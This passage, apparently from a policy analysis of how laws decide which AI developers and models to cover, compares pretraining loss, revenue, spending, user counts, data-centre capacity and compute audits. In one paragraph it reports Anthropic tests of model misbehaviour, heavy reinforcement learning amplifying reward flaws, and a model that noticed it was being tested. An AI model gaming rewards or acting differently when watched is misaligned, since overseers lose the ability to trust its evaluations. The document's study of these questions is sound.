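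Outsiders can't reproduce those internal scores either. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the research group, Anthropic adapted the public index by adding hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own, and the results are not directly comparable with Epoch's. A law that used Anthropic's version would again rely on figures that outsiders can't check, which is the problem a capability test was meant to solve.

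### OpenAI's proposal to compare pretraining loss

Lawmakers could also base a coverage test on pretraining loss. In the debate about slowing down, OpenAI's chief scientist argued on 22 November that developers should use this measure to compare their models and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and records the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The tester does the same for "really" and "like", giving the model the words that come before each, then takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. If the probabilities for the three words were 50%, 25% and 80%, the negative logarithms would be 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss would be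 their average, 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15, which means the model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely words each time. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

OpenAI published this figure for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. It measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

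Pretraining loss has some advantages as a coverage test. Unlike a benchmark score, it doesn't quickly reach its limit. A developer can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning begins, and can forecast it even earlier. Loss also reflects both better algorithms and more compute, so a model that reaches the same loss with a third of the compute would still be covered by a loss threshold, though it might fall below a compute threshold.

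Earlier research supports the idea that loss is related to ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on other tasks. But the researchers used the same source of text, method of dividing it into tokens and type of model, all of which differ between rival companies. They also studied models before reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what a finished model can do.

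### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss, which he calls an excellent research tool, doesn't depend at all on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. His examples come from OpenAI's models. The table lists them with Epoch's public scores, so an outsider can check his argument without relying on Anthropic's private benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss, from OpenAI | Anthropic's internal index | Epoch's public index, with interval |
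|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 is much more capable. Much of the later gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is less capable, and Epoch's intervals for the two models don't overlap. A law that covered models with a loss below 0.89 would have applied to GPT-4.5 and missed o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores on the company's index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

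Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how fast this gap grows. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he calculated the base model's loss and compared it with the finished model's ECI score. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models, regardless of loss, gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress came from something other than better prediction. If the same held for closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a model just outside a loss threshold in 2028 would be about 14 points more capable than one just outside it in 2026, roughly the difference between GPT-4o and o1.

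Kaplan's second argument is that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished product. Developers usually shrink the learning steps towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A developer could change that schedule, train the model partly on some other objective, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. Customers don't choose a model for its pretraining loss, so the company would lose almost no business, as 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) also reports. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but could be extremely capable in other respects.

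Kaplan also worries that, to stay under a limit, developers might start from a smaller base model and rely on much heavier reinforcement learning. He thinks this is more likely to produce badly behaved models because it amplifies any flaw in how the software rewards them. In Anthropic's automated tests, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the large Fable 5.2, although all four models tested went through similar later training. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the best at noticing that it was being tested. Still, a coverage test based on loss would create the same incentive, since a developer could avoid the law by moving effort from one stage of training to another.

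These arguments are strong against using loss alone, but Pachocki suggested limits based on loss together with other measurements. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Why the two companies' losses cannot be compared

Anthropic reported a loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and OpenAI reported 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so the two losses can't be compared, only the shapes of the curves.

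The choice of text matters because some text is easier to predict. Any model will have a lower loss on a program with many repeated lines than on a poem. A model will also tend to have a lower loss on text that resembles its training data. OpenAI may have trained its models on other code written by the same engineers, so a rival's model could do worse on OpenAI's sample just because its training data didn't include the company's habits and abbreviations.

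Loss per token depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, so that the negative logarithms of their predicted probabilities add up to 300 for both. If one model divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses are 300 ÷ 250 = 1.2 and 300 ÷ 200 = 1.5 per token. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives 0.3 for both.

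This can cause trouble even within one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of text was small.

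He thinks companies should publish their figures even if nobody can yet compare them between companies, because the trend within one company's models is informative. That trend is useful for following the pace of progress, but less useful for a coverage test, which has to apply the same threshold to every company, including a new one with no earlier models to compare.

### What an outside test of loss would need

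Ivanov's study shows that an outsider can measure loss properly when the weights are public. He used web text, code and other material written after all the models' training data ended, so none of them could have memorised it. He also adjusted for differences in how the models divide text into tokens. His main result hardly changed with the type of text, which suggests that OpenAI's choice of code may matter less than critics feared. But he had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too big for his machine.

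For closed models, the tester would need access that ordinary customers don't have. The developer would have to provide the base model from before reinforcement learning, because later training changes the probabilities a model gives to ordinary text. The tester would also need the probability of every token in the test passages. Carlini and colleagues used similar information to work out the width of OpenAI's models, so companies have a reason not to give it to the public.

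The test text would have to be new and secret, since a developer who had it in advance could train on it, or train the model to do badly on it. It should come from many fields, so that a developer couldn't avoid the law by neglecting one of them. There would also have to be enough text to measure small differences in loss. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and OpenAI's unreleased model has a loss of 0.732, a gap of only 0.029. If the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of about 1.5, each model's average loss would have a standard error of 0.015 on a sample of 10,000 tokens, about half the gap, and 0.0015 on a million tokens. A real test would need more text than this because neighbouring tokens tend to be hard or easy together, although using the same passages for both models would cancel out some of the error.

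An accurate measurement doesn't help if the developer hands over the wrong model. A company could build its product on one base model and give the tester another that skipped the final part of pretraining and so has a higher loss. The rules would have to specify when in training the loss is measured, and the tester would have to confirm from the company's records that the product was built on the base model it tested.

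An appointed auditor or a regulator could test the model on the developer's own computers, without taking the weights away. In September, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce shared safety standards. According to 机器之心, OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised to admit evaluators who would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's and could test unreleased models.

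Such access does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR had deep access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A coverage test requires less disclosure, because an evaluator who had measured a base model's loss could tell the public whether the loss was below the legal threshold and keep the number confidential.

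## Measuring the developer: revenue, spending, users and data centres

Some facts about a company are easier to check from outside than anything about its models. Revenue appears in audited accounts, pollsters can ask people which services they use, and satellites can photograph a data centre. Lawmakers have long used company-level thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues mention American labour law, which exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual gross revenue from some record-keeping, and banking law, which puts banks with at least $250 billion in assets under extra scrutiny. The banking threshold is easy to check because banks regularly report their assets to regulators. AI developers make no comparable reports about their size, so outsiders depend on what companies file or publish for other reasons.

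### Revenue

A frontier developer has to follow SB 53's heavier duties if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Anyone can check this for a company that sells shares to the public, which Anthropic filed to do in 2026. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), which draws on the company's amended filing. That is nearly three times the threshold, so Anthropic met the revenue test for 2026 whatever it earned in the rest of 2025.

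However, the public could not read this proof until Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) came out on 26 October, almost ten months after the revenue test for 2026 took effect on 1 January. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially given a draft of the filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. The SEC therefore had the draft nearly five months before the public could read the filing, but California's Attorney General, not the SEC, enforces SB 53.

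Until then, outsiders had press reports, which seem to have been accurate enough for this purpose. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeated a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The amended filing, published a few days later, gave $17 billion. The press was further off on profit, reporting an adjusted operating margin of 11% when the filing gave 15%, but profit doesn't affect whether SB 53 covers a developer.

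A private American company has no general duty to publish its accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, recounts that OpenAI's audited results for 2025 became public only because the journalist Ed Zitron obtained them and the *Financial Times* verified them. They showed revenue of $13.07 billion, 26 times the $500 million threshold, so nobody needed the exact figure to classify OpenAI. A company with revenue of $450 million or $550 million would be much harder to classify, and journalists would be less interested in it.

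In the United Kingdom, even private companies must file accounts, but they have up to nine months after their financial year ends to do so. A British developer's accounts for 2026 might not appear until the end of September 2027, when its status for 2027 would have only three months left. Small companies may file shortened accounts that leave out revenue.

The affiliates clause makes some companies easier to classify and others harder. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024, so outsiders don't need to know what DeepMind itself earned. DeepSeek is harder to classify because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls High-Flyer, a private Chinese hedge fund. If DeepSeek trained a model above California's compute threshold, the fund's revenue would probably count too, and outsiders could only guess at it.

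Control can be difficult to establish. Suppose a cloud company owns 45% of a start-up and appoints two of its five directors. The start-up earns $50 million a year and the cloud company earns $50 billion. The start-up is far above the revenue threshold if the cloud company controls it, and far below if not. Control may depend on a shareholders' agreement that the public can't read, though an auditor or a regulator with legal powers could ask for it.

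Two companies can also honestly report different revenue for the same sales. OpenAI and Anthropic have sold access to their models through cloud companies, which keep part of the money. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic counts everything customers pay as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a cost. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only the 20% it received. If a developer sells $300 million of access directly and cloud companies sell another $400 million, its revenue is $700 million by Anthropic's method and $380 million by OpenAI's earlier method. SB 53's phrase "gross revenues" may mean the higher figure, but the definition sets no accounting rule.

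### Developers with money but no sales

A developer can raise enough money from investors to train large models without having any revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025. It said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. A training run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations costs roughly $140 million, so $3 billion would pay for about 21 of them.

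If such a company trained one of these models, it would become a frontier developer but not a large one, so the heavier duties and the civil penalties would not apply to it. This could last for years while it trained the model and used it internally. If it then began selling the model one January, the heavier duties would start only the following January, however much it earned in the meantime.

An outsider may be able to verify that a company has raised a lot of money but has little revenue. Investors often announce large funding rounds, and a company with no product plainly has little revenue. But revenue is a poor proxy for the ability to build a dangerous model, so the company would fall outside the heavier duties even if its revenue were perfectly verified.

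### Spending on research

A test based on spending would cover this kind of company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws should cover large developers as companies instead of individual models. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the amount only as an illustration and say a law could also count spending on compute alone.

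They argue partly that the leading companies change more slowly than the leading models. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, few enough for legislators without technical training to keep track of. The compute threshold, by contrast, missed one of the most important changes in AI soon after lawmakers proposed it. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models, but was almost certainly trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

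They also argue that rules attached to a single large model would miss risks that come from a company's conduct. A developer may fail to protect an algorithm that would let a foreign government build powerful models, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. It may also run dozens of small models together, none of which passes the threshold alone.

Covering companies would also reduce what outsiders need to verify. Under SB 53, they need to know which of a developer's models passed 10^26 operations. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, they would need to establish only whether each company was covered that year. A covered company would report on all its models at regular intervals, and also whenever it made a decision that could greatly increase capabilities or risk, so nobody would have to decide whether an updated model was a new one.

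Establishing that fact isn't simple, but outsiders have some useful figures for Anthropic. You puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023. Press reports say it had spent $4.1 billion on training alone by 2025, a figure Epoch AI treats as covering all compute for research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would therefore clearly have covered Anthropic by 2026. Whether it would have done so in 2023 is uncertain, because research spending also includes salaries.

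A large technology group's published research spending is too broad a measure. Alphabet spent about $49 billion on research and development in 2024, but that includes self-driving cars, phones and ordinary software. The sample wording counts only work intended to produce AI with broad, human-like abilities. Google would certainly meet the threshold, but a car maker with a $5 billion research budget and a new AI laboratory might not, and outsiders could not find the relevant figure in its accounts. Companies could also disagree about which salaries and experiments to include.

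A plan to spend $1 billion is even harder to see, since it exists mainly in internal budgets, but contracts can provide a clue. Nolan reports that Anthropic's amended filing disclosed commitments of about $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. These commitments show that the company plans to spend a great deal, but much of the capacity will serve customers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries so that none passed the threshold. American law already has ways to deal with this. Banking regulators look for common control, labour law has a test for businesses that operate as one, and courts can sometimes disregard the separation between companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect any attempt to split up a frontier developer to be obvious, because there are so few of them. This seems right for a well-known laboratory,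 but less certain for a foreign group whose ownership is secret.

Bommasani and colleagues warn against generic tests of company size, which applies only partly to this proposal. A test limited to spending on advanced AI would mostly leave out big companies that do little AI work, but it would still miss a company that built an influential model cheaply. For example, DeepSeek would be exempt if it spent $300 million a year, however good its models were.

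Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for regulating them. They also suggest combining the two approaches as a sensible intermediate step, for example by covering the whole company once it has trained a model above 10^26 operations. SB 53, which became law less than three months after their paper, partly works this way, since a large frontier developer's framework must address the company's governance as well as its models.

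### Why the cost of one training run is hard to isolate

Lawmakers have also tried to measure the cost of a single model, as in SB 1047's $100 million test. Bommasani and colleagues say that this cost is hard to compare across developers.

The same computation can cost different amounts depending on whether the developer owns its chips and how long it assumes they will last. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. Epoch estimates that Anthropic paid the equivalent of $1.50 to $2.50 per H100-hour in 2024, so the run would have cost between $105 million and $175 million. A developer that owned its chips might instead divide their purchase price by their useful life. If each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment cost $40,000 and lasted four years, an hour would cost $1.14 and the run $80 million, before electricity. Assuming a six-year life would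 reduce the cost of the run to $53 million.

The price of computing also depends on the contract. Anthropic attributed its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to chips it had rented at short notice, which Nolan says cost significantly more than those under its long contracts. The same training run could therefore cost more in September than in December just because the developer had moved it to chips on a cheaper contract. Some suppliers are also investors. Almost half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, so an outsider can't assume that the two companies agreed on an ordinary market price.

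Company accounts don't separate one model from another, and their totals include costs that have nothing to do with AI. Anthropic's operating expenses of $17.5 billion in that quarter included a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity.

Even a published cost depends on what the developer chooses to include. DeepSeek calculated a cost of $5.576 million for V3 by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Many news reports treated this as the cost of developing the model, although it excluded earlier research and experiments.

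### Counting users in Europe

A test based on users would measure how many people a system could affect. The EU AI Act already uses one as a secondary criterion. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, it can consider the model's reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

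The EU has more experience with user counts under its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines. Services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. Each platform must publish its average every six months. The Commission then decides whether to designate the service, and the extra duties begin four months after designation. If a company gives no figure or a doubtful one, the Commission can use any other information it has.

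In February 2024 the messaging service Telegram declared 41 million monthly users in the EU, below the threshold of 45 million, although it had about 900 million worldwide. When the next figure was due in August, it stated only that it had "significantly fewer" than 45 million. The *Financial Times* reported that month that the European Commission was investigating whether Telegram had understated its numbers.

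A large survey could estimate how many people use Telegram, but finding out how many use the parts covered by the law would be harder. A pollster could ask a random sample of 10,000 Europeans whether they had used Telegram in the past month. If 10% said yes, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points, or 2.6 million people, which is precise enough to distinguish 41 million from 45 million. With a sample of 1,000, the margin would be 8.4 million. The law covers platforms that spread information to the public, and private messages don't count. Telegram's figure was for the parts of the service that might qualify as a platform, such as public channels. A survey would therefore have to ask people which features they had used, and many might not know.

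The Commission faced the same question with WhatsApp and designated it in January 2026 because its public channels had about 51.7 million monthly users in the EU. Far more Europeans use WhatsApp for private messages, which remain outside the duties that come with designation.

In September 2025, the EU's General Court ruled on who has to resolve this kind of uncertainty. The online fashion retailer Zalando had challenged its designation. More than 83 million people a month used its site, but Zalando sold many of the products itself, and the law applied only to the part where other companies sold theirs. Zalando estimated from the value of those sales that about 30 million users should count. The court upheld the designation, ruling that the Commission could count all 83 million because Zalando could not show which users had seen the other sellers' information. Zalando said it would appeal.

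The ruling gives companies a reason to keep good records, because the regulator may assume the higher figure if they can't support a lower one. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that couldn't separate one model's compute from another's might have to count both.

A week later, the same court ruled against the Commission in cases brought by Meta and TikTok. The Commission charges designated companies a supervision fee that depends on their user numbers, and had set out its method for counting users in its fee decisions. The court held that the Commission should have adopted the method through a more formal legal act. It annulled the decisions but kept their effects for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the mistake. A regulator that wants to replace a company's number with its own therefore needs a properly adopted method as well as good data.

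User counts can change quickly. OpenAI reported an average of 11.2 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to October 2024, 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025 and 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025. In a year, the count rose from a quarter of the threshold to more than two and a half times the threshold. The Commission responded to the last figure by assessing whether to designate ChatGPT. It also had to work out which service it would designate, because OpenAI's count covered only the search feature, not the whole chatbot.

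User counts would work less well as a coverage test for frontier models. A model kept for internal use has no outside users. The developer of an open-weight model can't count the people who run downloaded copies on their own computers. A business customer may count as one user even if it serves millions of people. User counts could still be useful for rules about widespread dependence on AI, because a popular service can do harm through its reach even if its model is not the most capable.

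### Estimating data-centre capacity

Training a very large model takes a lot of chips, and the buildings that house them are hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks the largest sites using satellite images, building and environmental permits, and company statements.

An analyst can estimate how many chips a data centre holds from its power capacity. Nearly all the power a chip uses turns into heat, which the site's cooling must remove. The analyst can count the cooling units on a satellite image, judge their size, and work out roughly how much heat they can remove, and so how much power the site can use. Permits for backup generators and reports about the site's electricity supply provide a check. The analyst then divides the power available for computing equipment by the power each chip needs. Images from different months also show when each building was finished.

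One of the largest sites is in Indiana, where Amazon built a campus for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier. Epoch AI estimates that it had more than 600 megawatts available for computing equipment in late 2025. It contained Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which need about 871 watts each, including their share of the power used by the servers and network. Dividing 610 megawatts by 871 watts gives about 700,000 chips.

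Epoch compares different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. A Trainium2 chip can perform about 1,299 trillion and an H100 about 1,979 trillion, so each Trainium2 counts as 0.66 of an H100. That makes the Indiana campus equivalent to roughly 460,000 H100s, close to Epoch's published figure of 470,000.

To estimate computing power from a site's electrical capacity, outsiders need to know which chips it uses. OpenAI disclosed that it had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. With only one type of chip, that could power about 1.3 million H100s, at 1,453 watts each, or enough of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to match the computing power of 2.3 million H100s. Epoch estimated the mix of chips from Nvidia's sales and arrived at the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s.

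Spending gives a second estimate. Epoch calculated that Anthropic was spending $3.58 billion a year on cloud compute at the end of 2024. At $1.95 per H100-hour and 8,760 hours a year, that would rent about 209,000 H100s.

| Developer and date | Evidence | Estimated H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | Power | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | Cloud spending | 1.64 million | 1.14–2.41 million |
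| OpenAI, end of 2024 | Power | 384,000 | 276,000–485,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | Cloud spending | 506,000 | 297,000–773,000 |
| Anthropic, end of 2024 | Cloud spending | 209,000 | 145,000–298,000 |

These intervals are much narrower than the uncertainty of about a factor of three that is plausible for a closed model's training compute. But both methods rely on information from companies or the press, and the two methods don't always agree. To estimate Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, Epoch started from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have used cheaper chips or added most of its capacity late in the year, or OpenAI may have been wrong about Anthropic's capacity.

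An outside observer also needs to know who uses the chips and what for. Cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a register of chip owners would list Amazon for the Indiana campus. Google uses some of its chips for its own models and some for advertising and search, and rents others to customers, including Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. A huge data centre is therefore weak evidence that anyone is training a frontier model in it.

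The estimates also go out of date quickly. The capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### What capacity reveals about a training run

A data centre's capacity sets an upper limit on training compute. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the Indiana campus could perform 10^26 operations in about six days and 1.4 × 10^27 in 90 days. Anthropic could therefore have trained a model there using far more compute than California's threshold, but outsiders can't tell from the campus's capacity whether it did.

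The number of chips a developer has sets only a loose upper limit on the compute used to train any one model, as Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026 shows. Epoch estimates that the company had the equivalent of over a million H100s at the end of 2025. If it could have used them all for one model, it would have reached 10^26 operations in about three days. Yet Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations.

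The limit is more useful for a small company. A developer with access to 2,000 H100s and no other chips would reach only about 5 × 10^25 operations, half of California's threshold, even if it trained one model on all of them for a year in 8 bits at 40% utilisation. A reliable count of chips can therefore show that a model is not covered, which a capability test rarely can. But the outsider has to know about every chip the company rents, which satellite images can't show.

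For large developers, the result depends on how they divide their compute among serving customers, running experiments and doing the final training runs for the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on serving users in 2025, a split of about 60% to 40%. The $4.1 billion could have paid for 29 training runs of 10^26 operations each, one run 29 times as large, or thousands of small experiments.

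Developers seem to use most of their research compute for experiments. *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (Epoch, 2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that only a minority went to the final training runs of released models. Since most counting rules exclude experiments, an outsider who attributed the whole research budget to released models would greatly overestimate their training compute.

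Anthropic has begun to publish some figures on how it uses compute. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposed that developers report how they allocate compute, and said outside evaluators working inside Anthropic would monitor such figures. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of its compute for AI research and development during 13–20 July 2026, and that research carried out by AI took about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

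These percentages show how the research budget was divided, not how large it was. Safety work took 3.6% of all Anthropic's compute if research took 60%, as in 2025, and 2.4% if research took 40%. Neither figure shows how much compute went into a particular model. A single week is also too short to show this, because a large training run can last months and might have started the day after the snapshot ended.

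*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that developers regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The aim is to make agreements to slow AI development enforceable. For a coverage test, the reports would also have to break down research compute by model.

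Lifland worries most that a developer could get round almost any limit by using compute that nobody effectively monitors. Outside estimates of capacity could help to expose this. If OpenAI had reported only 1 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, Epoch's interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million would have suggested that some were missing. But a training run of 10^26 operations needs only about 32,500 H100s for 90 days, less than 2% of OpenAI's estimated total. A developer that size could therefore omit the compute for a whole frontier training run from its report without being exposed by an outside estimate.

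## Auditing a developer's reported compute

Suppose a developer reports that its new model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. That is below California's threshold of 10^26, and the true total would have to be at least 25% higher than reported for SB 53 to cover the model. Estimates from public information are too rough to rule that out, but an auditor who can read the developer's records has a much better chance of doing so.

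In this example, the developer rented 20,000 H100 chips. Pretraining a model with 400 billion active parameters on 25 trillion tokens took 6 × 10^25 operations, and reinforcement learning then took another 2 × 10^25.

### What each record establishes

The auditor and the developer first have to agree on a counting rule, because the total depends on what the rule includes. The auditor can then collect six kinds of record. The figures in the table are for pretraining only.

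| Record | What it establishes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Run configuration | The planned size of the model, amount of text and number format | 400 billion active parameters; 500,000 steps of 50 million tokens; 16-bit |
| Job logs | Which chips worked on the run, when, and how long each step took | One step every 15 seconds for 88 days |
| Chip-hours | The most computing the run can have involved | 42 million |
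| Saved checkpoints | The model's real size, and its state at points during training | 100 copies, one every 5,000 steps |
| Cloud invoices | Chip-hours as counted by another company | $84 million at $2 per chip-hour |
| Power use | Whether the chips were busy | About 29 megawatts while training |

No single record is enough. In 42 million hours at peak speed, for instance, the chips could have performed 1.5 × 10^26 operations, well over the threshold. The auditor has to use the other records to find out how much of that capacity the run used:

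1. Multiply out the configuration. 500,000 steps of 50 million tokens make 25 trillion tokens, and 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations.
2. Compare the result with the job logs. Each step takes 1.2 × 10^20 operations, which 20,000 chips at 40% utilisation can perform in about 15 seconds. The whole run should therefore take 88 days. If the logs show 110 days, the auditor has to ask what the chips did in the other 22. They may have repeated work lost in crashes, or trained on text that the configuration doesn't mention.
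3. Compare the chip-hours in the logs with the invoices. If the cloud company billed for 60 million hours, the developer has to explain the other 18 million.
4. Open the checkpoints. The auditor can count the parameters and measure how well the first checkpoint predicts text. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens does no better than guessing, which gives a loss of about 11.5, the natural logarithm of 100,000. If the first checkpoint already has a loss of 2, the model had earlier training that the developer hasn't reported.
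5. Rerun a sample. Starting from a checkpoint, the auditor trains the model for 100 steps on the same text and compares the losses and step times with the logs. This takes 25 minutes on the full cluster and costs about $17,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

A power meter provides a rough check on a developer's compute logs. If the logs show the cluster idle for a week while the meter shows 29 megawatts, the logs are incomplete.

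Reinforcement learning is harder to audit. Suppose the model generated 20 trillion tokens of attempts at tasks and then trained on the best 1.7 trillion. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and training on one takes about six, so generation accounts for 1.6 × 10^25 operations and training for 4 × 10^24. Generating attempts is much the same work as serving customers, and the developer may log both in the same system. An auditor who looked only at training jobs would find 6.4 × 10^25 operations and miss the generation, which is a fifth of the total.

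An auditor who knows about both stages should still be able to estimate pretraining compute to within a few per cent and reinforcement learning compute to within perhaps 10% or 20%, which is enough to decide this case. For the run itself to be 25% larger than reported, several records would have to be wrong in the same direction, including invoices from another company.

### Accuracy and completeness

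All of these steps test whether the developer measured the reported run correctly (accuracy), not whether it reported every relevant run (completeness). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, similarly separates checks on declared uses of compute from checks that there are no undeclared ones. The second group covers both unexplained use of known data centres and undisclosed data centres.

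Checking that the report is complete is harder, because the auditor has to show that no compute was left out. Financial auditors have the same difficulty with debts, since they can check a recorded loan against the contract but have no entry to check if the loan was never recorded.

One approach is to account for all the developer's chips instead of only those used for one model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier confirms the entries, and the data centre then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

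How well this works depends on the size of the developer. To go from 8 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations, the developer in the example would need another 2 × 10^25, or about 14 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. Its 20,000 chips provide 175 million chip-hours a year. The auditor would have to account for all but 8% of them, which seems feasible.

A developer with a million H100s has 8.8 billion chip-hours a year and can supply 14 million in 14 hours. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic is already at least that large. If an auditor accounted for 99% of such a developer's computing over a year, the remaining 1% could still include 1.2 × 10^26 operations, enough to train a model above the threshold.

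The auditor could look for large jobs instead of accounting for every hour of computing. A very large training run normally keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, fills storage with checkpoints and involves many employees. The auditor could ask for a list of all jobs that used more than, say, 1,000 chips for more than a day, and interview the people who ran them. This would make a large undeclared run much harder to overlook, though it would help less with computing spread over many smaller jobs.

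The register also covers only the chips the auditor knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to show how incomplete public knowledge is. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more.

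Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a site of that size would take about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations. As dangerous models need less compute, they expect hidden capacity to be the first problem to become unmanageable, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are many more of those to search.

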